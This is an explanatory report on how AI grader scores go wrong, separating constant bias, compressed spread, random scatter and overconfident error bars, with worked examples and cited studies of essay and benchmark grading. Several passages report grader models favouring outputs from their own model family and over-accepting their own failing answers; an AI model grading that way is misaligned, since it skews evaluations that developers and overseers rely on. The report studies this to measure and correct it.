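# Separating directional bias from miscalibrated spread in AI evaluator judgments

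## What an AI grader is and how its scores can be wrong

Directional bias and miscalibrated spread are two kinds of error in the scores that people and language models give to the output of AI systems. Much of what a language model writes, such as an essay or a piece of legal reasoning, has no answer key, so a *grader* has to read it and score it. The grader is often a second language model, which receives the text with a set of instructions and returns a score. A grader has a directional bias if its scores are consistently too high or too low. Its spread is miscalibrated if its scores cover too narrow or too wide a range, or if it attaches the wrong amount of uncertainty to each one.

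Evaluators use AI graders mainly because they cost less. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes expert graders as the gold standard but too slow and expensive for large tests. Cheap automatic measures that count matching words, it says, often miss the meaning of a long answer. In the report's trial, non-expert research assistants took about four hours to grade 48 biology answers. The best model graders matched or beat non-experts in several cases, at less than a thousandth of the cost. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives consistency as another reason. One grader can apply the same rubric, a written list of score levels with the conditions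 an answer must meet for each, to every system under test. The guidance also says evaluators should check the grader's bias and calibration.

### The forms a grade takes

AI graders often give a whole number from 1 to 5. They may instead give a pass or fail verdict, a probability that the answer is correct, or a score with an interval around it. *UQLM* (2025), which describes a software package for measuring uncertainty in language models, offers four grading templates: correct or incorrect; correct, uncertain, or incorrect; any number from 0 to 1; and a five-point scale converted to values from 0 to 1. Some graders only pick the better of two answers. Uniform harshness cannot distort that choice because it has no absolute level.

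A score of 0.8 can be a mark, meaning most of full credit, or a probability that the answer is correct. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked thirteen model graders for a single number between 0 and 1 and treated it as a probability, so about 80 percent of the answers that receive 0.8 should be correct. Testing this takes a group of answers, because one answer alone can't show that the probability is wrong.

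Intervals work similarly. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, put intervals around model graders' scores on a scale from 1 to 5 and measured their coverage, the share of cases in which the human score fell inside. When GPT-4o mini graded summaries for coherence, one method's intervals covered the human score 93 percent of the time, but their average width was 2.87 points on a scale that spans only four.

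### Reference labels and audit samples

Judging a grade wrong requires a *reference label*, the score or verdict that an evaluator takes as the standard. Sometimes a computer can supply it. Afrin and Shihab, for example, ran official unit tests on generated code and compared the last number in a mathematics answer with the known solution. For open-ended work, the label usually comes from people. In Dev and colleagues' study, three biologists with doctorates graded each of the 48 biology answers, and the average of their marks was the reference label.

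Human labels also contain measurement error, as Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) argue in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*. Testing companies keep large pools of trained, experienced raters, whereas AI developers often hire through crowdsourcing sites or for short projects. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measured agreement in a public set of summary ratings by 15 trained people. They used quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and counts large disagreements more heavily. Kappa was 0.31 for coherence and 0.50 for factual accuracy. These low values are partly an artefact of most raters giving top marks to nearly everything, which left little variation in the scores. Still, a grader can only be "too harsh" relative to a particular reference, and that reference may also be wrong.

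Evaluators use a model grader because they can't get reference labels for every case. They label some of the cases, and those with both a grader's score and a reference label form the *audit sample*. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that checking mainly the outputs a model is unsure about underrepresents the mistakes it makes confidently. They sorted outputs into bands by stated confidence and drew cases at random from each band, in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, they could estimate a model's accuracy on a test of 8,000 questions with a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points. The true accuracy was 80.5 percent. The model's stated confidence did not have to be accurate, because they used it only to sort the cases.

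*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, reports an audit of two model graders that judged the same 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252. One of the study's authors labelled all 252, plus 252 on which the graders agreed, without seeing either verdict. Disagreements made up half of this sample but only about a twelfth of all responses, so the researchers weighted the two halves to match their true frequencies. After weighting, one grader (a DeepSeek model) agreed with the human on 91.4 percent of verdicts and the other (a Claude model) on 90.0 percent. The DeepSeek model tended to reject answers that the human accepted, while the Claude model tended to accept answers that the human rejected. This difference in the direction of error doesn't show up in the agreement rates, and it is more useful to know than the 1.4-point gap between them. The gap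 is weak evidence for preferring either grader, because the labels came from only one person, who was also an author of the study.

### Ten answers and four graders

An invented example shows the errors separately. Ten answers, A to J, have reference scores between 2 and 5 on a five-point scale. Four graders score them and can give fractional scores. The fourth grader also gives an error bar of ±0.1, which is meant to contain the reference score 95 percent of the time.

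| Answer | Reference | Shifted | Compressed | Scattered | Overconfident (±0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2.75 | 3 | 1.75 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2.75 | 1 | 2.25 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3.25 | 4 | 2.75 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 3.25 | 2 | 3.25 |
| E | 3 | 2 | 3.25 | 3 | 3 |
| F | 4 | 3 | 3.75 | 5 | 4.25 |
| G | 4 | 3 | 3.75 | 4 | 3.75 |
| H | 4 | 3 | 3.75 | 3 | 4 |
| I | 5 | 4 | 4.25 | 5 | 5 |
| J | 5 | 4 | 4.25 | 5 | 5 |
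| Mean | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.51 | 1.28 | 1.04 |
| Correlation with reference | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.798 | 0.98 |

The *mean* is the ordinary average. The *standard deviation* measures how far scores typically lie from their mean. It is calculated by squaring each score's distance from the mean, averaging the squares, and taking the square root.

The shifted grader marks every answer one point low. Psychometricians, who study measurement in testing, call this severity, and they call the opposite error leniency. If the pass mark is 3, this grader passes only five of the eight answers that deserve to pass. Adding one point to every score corrects the error.

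Adding a constant cannot correct the compressed grader, because its mean is already right. This grader halves each score's distance from the mean, so the gap between the best and worst answers shrinks from three points to one and a half. Psychometricians use the term centrality for raters who keep to the middle of the scale in this way. With a pass mark of 4, the grader passes two answers where the reference passes five. Doubling each of its scores and subtracting 3.5 corrects the spread.

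Both repairs are straight lines, and such lines can be found in general by fitting a *regression line*. If j is the grader's score and y is the reference label, the line predicts y as α + βj, with the intercept α and the slope β chosen to make the squared prediction errors as small as possible in total. The slope equals the correlation between j and y (defined below) times the standard deviation of y, divided by the standard deviation of j. The intercept is set so that the line passes through the mean of j and the mean of y. The fit gives α = 1 and β = 1 for the shifted grader, and α = −3.5 and β = 2 for the compressed grader. In both cases the corrected scores match the reference labels exactly.

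The scattered grader has the right mean, and its errors follow no pattern that a linear correction could remove. Its typical error, the square root of the average squared error, is 0.77 points, and the best linear correction, with a slope of 0.64, reduces this only to 0.62. The slope is below 1 because a very high or very low mark from an erratic grader is partly luck, so it should be pulled towards the mean. The correction for the compressed grader would push marks away from the mean, turning the scattered grader's 5 into 6.5 and its 1 into −1.5. Reducing the scatter requires more information, from a better rubric, a better model or additional graders. Averaging repeated runs of the same model removes only the part of the scatter that changes from run to run.

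The overconfident grader's scores are accurate enough, never more than a quarter of a point off, but its error bars are too narrow. Its stated standard deviation, s, is 0.05, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.1 either way if errors follow the bell curve. That interval contains the reference score for only four of the ten answers, because the actual standard deviation of the errors, σ, is about 0.19. The fix is to leave the scores unchanged and make the error bars roughly four times as wide. Real models also err in this direction. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked several models for 99 percent intervals around their own rough numerical estimates, and the intervals contained the true answer 65 percent of the time on average. Those models were estimating quantities rather than grading, but their intervals were also too narrow.

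Wider error bars can also hide a consistent bias. If the shifted grader reported an interval of one point on either side of each score, every interval would contain the reference score, but every score would still be one point too low.

### Why correlation misses a shift or a squeeze

The *correlation*, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. To calculate it, we multiply each answer's deviation from the mean in one set by its deviation from the mean in the other, average the products, and divide by both standard deviations. r lies between −1 and 1.

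If every score j is replaced by α + βj, where β is any positive number, the mean changes by the same rule, so α cancels out of every distance from the mean and each distance is multiplied by β. The average product and the standard deviation of the grader's scores are therefore both multiplied by β. Computing r involves dividing by that standard deviation, so β cancels and r is unchanged. This is why the shifted and compressed graders both reach 1.00. A grader could score all ten answers between 4.90 and 4.99 and still have a perfect correlation, as long as the gaps between scores were in the right proportions. The formula does not use stated error bars.

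Evaluators nonetheless use correlation to admit or reject graders. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a comparison of model graders with human annotators, first requires an r of at least 0.80. The shifted and compressed graders would pass easily, and the scattered one would just miss. The study then tests chance-corrected agreement, which a full-point shift would lower. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports the mean absolute error (the average size of the mistakes) beside the correlation, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient by a constant amount can keep a high r while its scores are far from the human ones. Mean absolute error does reflect a shift, but it combines different kinds of error in one number. In the example it is 1.0 for the shifted grader, 0.6 for the scattered one and 0.45 for the compressed one, so the shifted grader looks the worst even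 though its error is easy to correct.

The problem also occurs in real grading. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays. Each model's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, but the models' average marks differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns researchers against the common practice of showing high agreement with people and then running significance tests on the raw model scores. In Arawjo's simulations, for many agreement measures on numeric scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

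### Shifting and stretching a probability

Shifting or stretching probabilities directly can push them outside the range from 0 to 1. Adding 0.2 to 0.9, for example, gives 1.1. The usual solution is to work with *log-odds*. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, while 0.8 has about 1.4, 0.99 about 4.6, and 0.2 about −1.4. Log-odds can take any value, so we can adjust them with a linear formula, a + b × logit(p), and convert the result back into a probability between 0 and 1. The intercept a raises or lowers all the probabilities together. The slope b spreads them out or pulls them towards 0.5; with a = 0 and b = 0.5, a stated 0.99 becomes about 0.91 and a stated 0.8 becomes about 0.67.

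Ranking statistics can miss errors in probabilities, just as correlation can miss errors in scores. Afrin and Shihab note that a strictly increasing correction, which includes every such line with a positive b, doesn't change the chance that a correct answer receives a higher probability than an incorrect one. A grader can therefore rank answers well and still give them poorly calibrated probabilities.

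Every answer in the table has a reference score, so each grader's errors are easy to see. In practice, there are usually thousands of scores but reference labels for perhaps a hundred of them, and a real grader may be harsh, compressed, erratic and overconfident all at once. How can each error be estimated separately from so few labels? When can a single straight line correct both the shift, through its intercept, and the compression, through its slope? And what do we gain from rater models, the statistical models from educational testing that estimate each grader's harshness together with the quality of each answer?

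## Directional bias: grading everything too high or too low

Directional bias is the average amount by which a grader's scores exceed the reference labels. It is written E[j − y], where E is the expected value, or average, over a population of cases. The bias is negative for a severe grader and positive for a lenient one. The shifted grader in the table above has a bias of −1.

A bias figure only makes sense alongside the set of answers it covers. The compressed grader in the table has no bias over all ten answers, but it has a bias of +0.75 over the two weakest and −0.75 over the two strongest. A developer who tested it only on weak answers would call it lenient. The overall bias is the average of the biases in each group of answers, weighted by group size, so it can change when the mix of answers changes even if the grader doesn't.

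The definition also works for pass or fail verdicts if a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Then j − y is +1 for a wrong pass, −1 for a wrong fail and 0 for a correct verdict, so the bias is the share of wrong passes minus the share of wrong fails. A grader that wrongly passes 4 percent of all answers and never wrongly fails one overstates the pass rate by 4 percentage points. A grader that wrongly passes 2 percent of all answers and wrongly fails another 2 percent is equally accurate but has no bias.

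A grader can have almost no bias on average and still get individual scores wrong. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared five model graders with human experts. Grok 4.3's scores were only 2 percentage points too high on average because its high and low errors mostly cancelled out, but the typical gap between its score and the experts' was 13 points, the largest of the five.

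### Shifts that vary with the output

In the simplest case the grader adds or subtracts the same amount everywhere. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out a family of regressions that separate this constant from other biases. A simplified version is:

score = overall level + grader + author + (grader × author) + length

The regression estimates each term on the right. The grader term is the constant shift, and the author term reflects how good each system's answers are. The grader × author term has a separate value for every pairing, so it captures favouritism. The length term shows whether longer answers score higher, though they may score higher because they are better. Dubois and colleagues used simulated data, so their examples show how to separate the biases but not how large they are in practice.

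*SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that respond to computer break-ins, found a nearly constant shift between graders. The GPT grader gave the lowest scores, and the Claude and Gemini graders scored slightly above average, with much the same pattern for every system tested. No grader noticeably favored its own model family.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that a model grader scored work higher than human raters did, by an amount that depended on which models people had used to produce it. Work produced with GPT models averaged 3.85 from the grader and 3.52 from the human raters. For work produced with Claude models, the averages were 3.56 and 3.40. The grader was about twice as lenient towards the GPT work, so subtracting its average leniency from every score would still leave the GPT work slightly too high and the Claude work slightly too low.

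A lenient grader overrates its own answers along with everyone else's, so overrating itself doesn't prove favouritism. To account for this, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, divided the rate at which a grader wrongly accepted its own failing outputs by the rate at which it wrongly accepted failing outputs from unrelated models. On programming tasks, where unit tests determine correctness, GPT-5's ratio was about 20, although such errors were rare because 97 percent of its verdicts were correct. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with detailed rubrics, self-preference moved systems' scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points relative to a panel of graders.

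The evidence on length is mixed. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models compare pairs of news article summaries. The longer summary won 74 percent of the comparisons that had a winner. This fell to 57 percent when the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length. They had no human labels, so some of the longer summaries may have won because they were better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) avoided this problem by padding answers with filler, which adds length but no quality. Three graders preferred the padded answers, while a Claude model slightly preferred the originals.

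*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no length bias in 21 models. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was never above 0.011, whereas Zarei and colleagues found about 0.25 before they controlled length. Both studies used GPT-4o-mini and gpt-oss-120b as graders, so the choice of models can't fully explain the gap. Norman and colleagues used general chat questions and a single rubric, and length bias probably depends on the task and the instructions as well as the grader.

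Directional bias can also vary with the subject of a text. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine models labeled social media comments for hate speech, and all nine flagged comments more readily than the median human. Every model flagged comments about Muslims even more readily than it usually did, and the models generally flagged comments about gay people less readily than usual.

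### Measuring bias without reference labels

If two graders score the same answers, the difference between their biases is

E[j₁ − y] − E[j₂ − y] = E[j₁ − j₂]

Subtracting one grader's scores from another's on the same items cancels out the reference labels, so an evaluator can tell which grader is harsher, and by how much, without labelling anything. But this also cancels out any error the graders share, so two graders that are both a point too lenient will show no bias relative to each other.

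Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured favouritism by comparing graders. Models from four families judged pairs of answers written by models from the same four families. Every family's answers received more support from its own graders than from other families' graders, by between 3.4 and 8.4 points. The difference was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. Qwen answers received 62 percent of the available support from Qwen graders and 54.4 percent from the others, while Yi answers received about 50 percent from Yi graders and 42.1 percent from the others. Comparing the support each grader gave its own family and other families would have been misleading, because Qwen's answers were the strongest in the panel and Yi's the weakest. Qwen graders gave other families' answers only 46 percent on average, which would suggest strong favouritism, while Yi graders gave them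 about 50 percent, which would suggest almost none.

Directional bias can be measured without any individual reference labels if the reference average is known, because the average error, E[j − y], equals E[j] − E[y]. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, asked GPT-5-mini to sort every chief executive in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, into fifths by performance, from 1 for the worst to 5 for the best. Equal fifths would average 3, but the model's ratings averaged about 3.57, and it put only 0.2 percent of the executives in the bottom fifth.

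### Who sets the zero point

Calling a grader severe or lenient assumes that the reference has zero bias. If the reference is itself too lenient by an amount c, every grader measured against it will seem harsher than it is by c. For example, a grader that seems half a point harsh against a reference that is one point lenient is half a point lenient.

Rilke and Sliwka's study includes a case where the true answer was available. In an earlier experiment, human supervisors had seen part of a worker's results on a typing task and estimated the worker's overall percentage of correct entries. Supervisors who knew that their rating would set the worker's bonus rated about 9.7 points higher than the others for the same results. GPT-5-mini received the same information, and mentioning a bonus did not change its ratings. For a worker with average results, whose expected true score is about 42.5, the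 fitted ratings are about 43 from supervisors without a bonus to award, 52 from those with one, and 43 from the model. An evaluator who used the supervisors with a bonus to award as the reference would conclude that the model was almost ten points too harsh, even though its rating was about right.

A lenient reference can't support claims about an absolute level, such as "this grader is too strict" or "60 percent of these answers deserve to pass". It can still show the gap between two graders and which of them is harsher. It can also show whether one grader's severity has changed over time, as long as the reference hasn't changed. These comparisons assume that the reference is equally lenient on every answer. If human raters are particularly generous to long answers, a grader that isn't will seem biased against long answers.

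### Twelve models grade 2,377 essays

The most detailed audit of severity in model graders is Sunkavalli's, whose Brazilian results came up earlier. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen graded 977 Brazilian practice essays for the ENEM, the national secondary school exam. Eleven of the models also graded 1,400 English essays from an older public collection; the provider had withdrawn the twelfth, Claude Sonnet 4, by then. Each model scored every essay it graded at least three times. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the scores and amended them once, before computing any of the main results. The dates come from the author's own files, so nobody else has confirmed them.

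The table gives each model's average difference from the human score on the ENEM's 1,000-point scale, and its correlation with the human scores.

| Grader | Difference from human score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 |
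| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The 219-point gap between the most lenient and the harshest model has a 95 percent confidence interval of 212 to 226. Someone who chose a grader by correlation would pick Claude Opus 4.6, which gives scores that are 147 points too low.

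The human scores are a weak zero point because they come from websites that correct students' practice essays, and the dataset doesn't include the raters' identities or number. Sunkavalli therefore measured severity again from the models' own average. The order and the 219-point spread stayed the same, as the algebra above implies. These results support the claim that Claude Sonnet 4.6 is far harsher than Llama 3.3, but not the claim that Llama 3.3 is lenient, which depends on the zero point.

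The English essays have a better reference, with two trained raters for each essay. In each of the four essay sets, the two raters' averages differed by at most 1 percent of the score range, while those of the harshest and most lenient models differed by 15 to 33 percent. Eleven models will naturally have a wider gap than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations and found that the models' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters'. A standard deviation based on two raters is a rough estimate, but the models varied more in all four sets. Every model, including Llama 3.3, was harsher than the trained raters on every set.

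Some of a grader's severity could come from the rubric's wording. Sunkavalli had eleven models grade a sample of essays with a reworded rubric, then compared their severity rankings under the two rubrics using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they agree on only half. In Portuguese τ was 0.89, so about 3 of the 55 pairs of models switched order. In English it was 0.56, or about 12 pairs, well below the 0.8 threshold Sunkavalli had set in advance. The models still disagreed widely after the rewording. On one English set, the gap between the harshest and most lenient models was 33 percent of the score range with the original rubric and 26 percent with the new one. So there is good evidence that models differ greatly in severity on English essays, but their severity ranking may only hold for one wording.

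### Averages, pass marks and rankings

A directional bias moves the average score by exactly its own size, but its effect on how many answers pass depends on how many lie near the pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 on the Brazilian essays, 56 percent of all essays passed under the human score but failed under Nova Lite. Adding the average shift back to Nova Lite's scores cut these wrong fails to 10 percent but raised wrong passes from 1 to 16 percent. On one English set, with one trained rater as the standard, the median model wrongly failed 66 percent of all essays, compared with 4 percent for the other trained rater.

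It is less clear that severity affects which grader an evaluator should choose. Sunkavalli ranked the twelve models by quadratic weighted kappa, the agreement measure described earlier. Unlike correlation, kappa usually falls when a grader is harsh. Sunkavalli estimated each model's shift on half of the essays, removed it from the model's scores on the other half, and ranked the models again. Sixteen of the 66 pairs of models switched order, but the largest reversal was 0.029 in kappa. By randomly shuffling the corrections, Sunkavalli found that a reversal would have to exceed 0.107 to be distinguishable from chance.

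This null result rules out very little. Before the correction, the top five models had kappas between 0.336 and 0.367, and the test, with a threshold of 0.107, couldn't have detected a real change in their order. The result does suggest that severity doesn't completely change how graders rank by agreement, so evaluators can probably choose a grader first and correct its severity afterwards.

The test also examined only whether bias changes the ranking of *graders*, not the ranking of the essays or of the AI systems under evaluation. If one grader with a constant shift scores every system, the shift cancels and the systems' ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if different graders score different systems. Suppose system A deserves 3.6 and system B deserves 3.0. If the shifted grader from the earlier table scores A and an accurate grader scores B, A gets 2.6 and ranks below B. Even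 a single grader can put systems in the wrong order if its bias depends on which system wrote the answer, as Pombal and colleagues found on HealthBench.

### Newer models

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), the newest large comparison, found much smaller biases. It tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, each with three prompts and four rating scales. The models rated how positive or how toxic single sentences were, and their ratings were compared with the average of 10 to 15 people's ratings. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average size of the bias was 0.11 points, or about 2 percent of the range, compared with about 9 percent in the Brazilian essay audit.

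Newer models are probably not the main reason bias was smaller in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested in both studies. It scored the English essays 31 percent of the range below the trained raters on average, whereas no combination of model, prompt and scale in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study was off by more than 13 percent. Rating one sentence for one quality is simpler than marking an essay. Within their study, bias was also larger for toxicity (0.16 points), on which people agreed less, than for sentiment (0.07 points). The scale mattered too, with the models overrating toxicity by an average of 0.31 points on a scale from −3 to 3.

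The direction of the bias varies. Most models were harsh on the essays, but four of the five graders in the Arabic benchmark were lenient. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that each model tended to err in the same direction on both of their rating tasks, and that the choice of model affected the direction more than the prompt or the scale did.

The models also marked answers to very hard exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer provided. Accuracy averaged 96.5 percent, so even if every mistake went the same way, the pass rate would be off by at most 3.5 points on average. Wrong passes made up 81 percent of the mistakes with a short prompt and 52 percent with a long, detailed one. On questions where nearly all the graders agreed, every mistake by GPT-5.5 was a wrong fail and every mistake by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a wrong pass. Another Gemini model had written the answers,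 so favouritism towards its own model family may explain some of Gemini 3.7 Flash's leniency.

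## Compressed and stretched scores

A grader compresses the scale if its scores rise by less than one point for each extra point in the reference label, and stretches it if they rise by more. The compressed grader in the table of ten answers, which scored weak answers too high and strong ones too low, adds only half a point for each extra point in the reference label.

### How the grader uses the scale, and what a correction needs

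That half point is the slope of a regression line that predicts the grader's score j from the reference label y. It describes how the grader uses the scale. A correction needs the opposite regression, which predicts y from j, because the evaluator knows j and wants to estimate y. With SD for standard deviation, the slopes are:

slope of j on y = r × SD(j) / SD(y)

slope of y on j = r × SD(y) / SD(j)

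The slope of y on j is the β of the linear correction. Multiplying it by the slope of j on y gives r², so the two slopes are reciprocals only if the correlation is perfect. The compressed grader has no scatter, and its slopes are 0.5 for j on y and 2 for y on j. The scattered grader's errors average to zero at every reference score, so its slope of j on y is exactly 1 and it neither compresses nor stretches the scores, but its slope of y on j is only 0.64.

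Correcting for compression means stretching a grader's scores, while correcting for scatter means shrinking them, so the two corrections can cancel. Suppose the reference labels have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, and a grader halves every difference between answers and adds scatter with a variance of 0.25. The variance of its scores is then 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Their covariance with the labels, the average product of their deviations from their means, is also 0.5. The slope of the scores j on the labels y is 0.5/1 = 0.5, while the slope of y on j is 0.5/0.5 = 1. Although this grader is badly compressed, stretching its scores would make them worse. Doubling each score's distance from the mean would also double the scatter, raising the average squared error from 0.5 to 1.

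Researchers often report the ratio of the standard deviations instead of a slope, but scatter also increases this ratio. The scattered grader's standard deviation is 25 percent too large even though the grader doesn't stretch the scale.

In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 American school essays from 1 to 6. The models gave a 2, 3 or 4 97 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human raters, and the median model's standard deviation was 0.62 times the human one. Kimi-K2.6 had an average bias of only −0.01 points but compressed the scale like the others. Essays that people scored 1 received an average of 2.15 from the models, and essays that people scored 6 received 4.00. The models' average therefore rose 1.85 points while the human score rose five, a slope of j on y of about 0.37.

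### Why a flawless grader can look compressed

Part of that low slope comes from errors in the human scores. An essay with a very high score is usually good, but its rater was probably also a little generous, so a second rater would on average score it lower. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose true quality θ has a variance of 1, the human label y equals θ plus independent error with a variance of 0.5, and a flawless grader's score j equals θ. The labels then have a variance of 1.5 and a covariance of 1 with the scores, so the slope of j on y is 1/1.5 = 0.67. Essays labeled three points above the mean are on average only two points above it in true quality, so the grader seems to mark them a point too low. It also seems to mark essays labeled three points below the mean a point too high. The slope of y on j is 1/1 = 1, which correctly indicates that the scores need no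 stretching.

More generally, independent label error multiplies the slope of j on y by the label's *reliability*, the share of its variance that reflects real differences in quality. In this example the reliability is 0.67. Label error can only pull the slope towards zero, so a slope well above 1 is good evidence of stretching, but label error alone may explain a slope below 1. Two independent ratings of each essay help to check this. If both raters are equally accurate, the slope of one's scores on the other's is the reliability of a single rating.

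*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports these slopes for 258 essays by learners of English. Two trained raters had scored six traits of each essay, such as grammar and vocabulary, from 1 to 5. The slope of j on y was between 0.29 and 0.44 for five AI graders, and the slope of one rater's scores on the other's was 0.50. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that this comparison favors the AI graders, because the reference for their slopes was the average of the two raters' scores, which contains less error than one rater's scores.

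The formula gives the size of that advantage. A slope of 0.50 between raters means that a single rating contains as much error variance as real variance. Averaging two ratings halves the error variance, which matches the example above, so a flawless grader would have had a slope of about 0.67. Dividing the AI graders' slopes by 0.67 gives 0.43 to 0.66, so they did compress the scale, but by less than the raw slopes suggest.

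These graders were also harsh, and the two errors needed separate corrections. Adding one level to every score raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's exact agreement with the labels from about 30 to 60 percent, but didn't change its slope, apart from the effect of scores that hit the top of the scale.

For the American essays, Rangel and Davalos cite a human–human agreement of 0.745 in quadratic weighted kappa. This equals the slope between raters when each rater serves as both predictor and outcome in the regression. If one rating is about as reliable as the reference score, a flawless grader would have a slope near 0.75. The models' slope of 0.37 is half that, so they probably compress the scale by about half.

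Grouping essays by length gives another check. From the shortest fifth of the essays to the longest, the average human score rose by 2.2 points, but the median model's rose by only about 0.9. Regression to the mean can't explain this gap, because a word count contains no rater error. The gap could still reflect a disagreement about how much length should count. Rangel and Davalos note that models that give less weight to length may be following the rubric more closely than people do.

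### A check with two human raters

In Sunkavalli's audit, twelve models scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Overall, the models were 88 points too harsh. Relative to that average, they were 150 points too generous to the weakest essays and 128 points too harsh on the strongest. But the audit used the same human scores to sort the essays into fifths and to measure the models' deviations, so regression to the mean would create this kind of pattern even for a flawless grader.

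Each English essay had two raters, so Sunkavalli used rater 1's scores to form the groups and rater 2's scores as the reference. Rater 2's errors are unrelated to the grouping, so they average out within each group, and a flawless grader would deviate from rater 2 by the same amount in every group. A compressed grader's deviation would fall from the weakest group to the strongest.

On two of the four essay sets, the deviation fell for all eleven models, by a median of 0.72 points on a 5-point range in one set and 3.28 points on a 12-point range in the other. A third set showed no compression. On the fourth, which contained long narratives, the deviation rose by a median of 2.04 points on a 25-point range. Compression therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

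As a placebo, Sunkavalli compared rater 1 with rater 2 in the same way. Where the models compressed scores, this comparison gave a positive slope, the opposite of compression. That is reassuring, but the comparison is not a neutral baseline because rater 1's errors helped decide the groups. Rater 1 should therefore look generous in the top group and harsh in the bottom one even if the two raters are equally good. Using rater 2 as the reference is a stronger safeguard than the placebo.

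The Brazilian essays have only one human score each, so nobody can run this check on them. Sunkavalli treats the +62 and −216 as upper bounds on the effect.

### Ceilings and floors

The ends of a scale can also make a grader's scores look compressed. Suppose a grader on a scale from 1 to 5 is equally likely to be right, one point too high or one point too low, but has to stay within the scale. Answers that deserve a 5 then average 4.67, and answers that deserve a 1 average 1.33. With equal numbers of answers at each level, the slope of j on y is 0.87, although the grader has no preference for the middle.

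*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a dementia screening task in which patients draw a clock and the grader scores the drawing from 0 to 5. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a reference score of 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 drawings with a reference score of 5. Errors on these drawings can only go towards the middle because 0 and 5 are the ends of the scale, so the counts alone don't prove that the model avoids extremes.

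An image model trained on human-scored drawings is a fairer comparison because it was subject to the same limits. It erred towards the middle on 25.6 percent of all drawings, while GPT-5 did so on 34.0 percent. GPT-5's scores were slightly more compressed, with a slope 0.049 lower (95 percent confidence interval 0.002 to 0.096).

GPT-5 gave the top score to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 and to only 22 that deserved a 5. Zhang and colleagues infer that it can give extreme scores but tends not to. The numbers fit at least as well with a model that can't distinguish drawings that deserve a 4 from those that deserve a 5.

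Giving GPT-5 thirty scored example drawings, five for each level, raised its accuracy on the best drawings from 22 to 52 percent and on the worst from 35 to 41 percent. Taking the medical language out of the prompt cut accuracy on the best drawings to 5 percent, so caution about making a diagnosis probably didn't cause the compression.

Examples can also increase compression. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), scored examples moved the models' essay marks towards the human average without improving how well the models ranked the essays. The human markers hardly agreed with each other, with an average rank correlation of 0.054 between pairs. When a grader can't tell good essays from bad ones, marking them all near the average reduces its typical error.

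### Central tendency in human ratings

Managers who rate employees show a similar pattern. Rilke and Sliwka review published ratings from firms with five-level scales, where managers rarely use the two lowest levels and most often choose the middle level or the one above. GPT-5-mini rated about 60 percent of chief executives "Meets Expectations" when the levels had ordinary verbal labels. This clustering doesn't prove compression, because many of the people rated may have performed about equally well.

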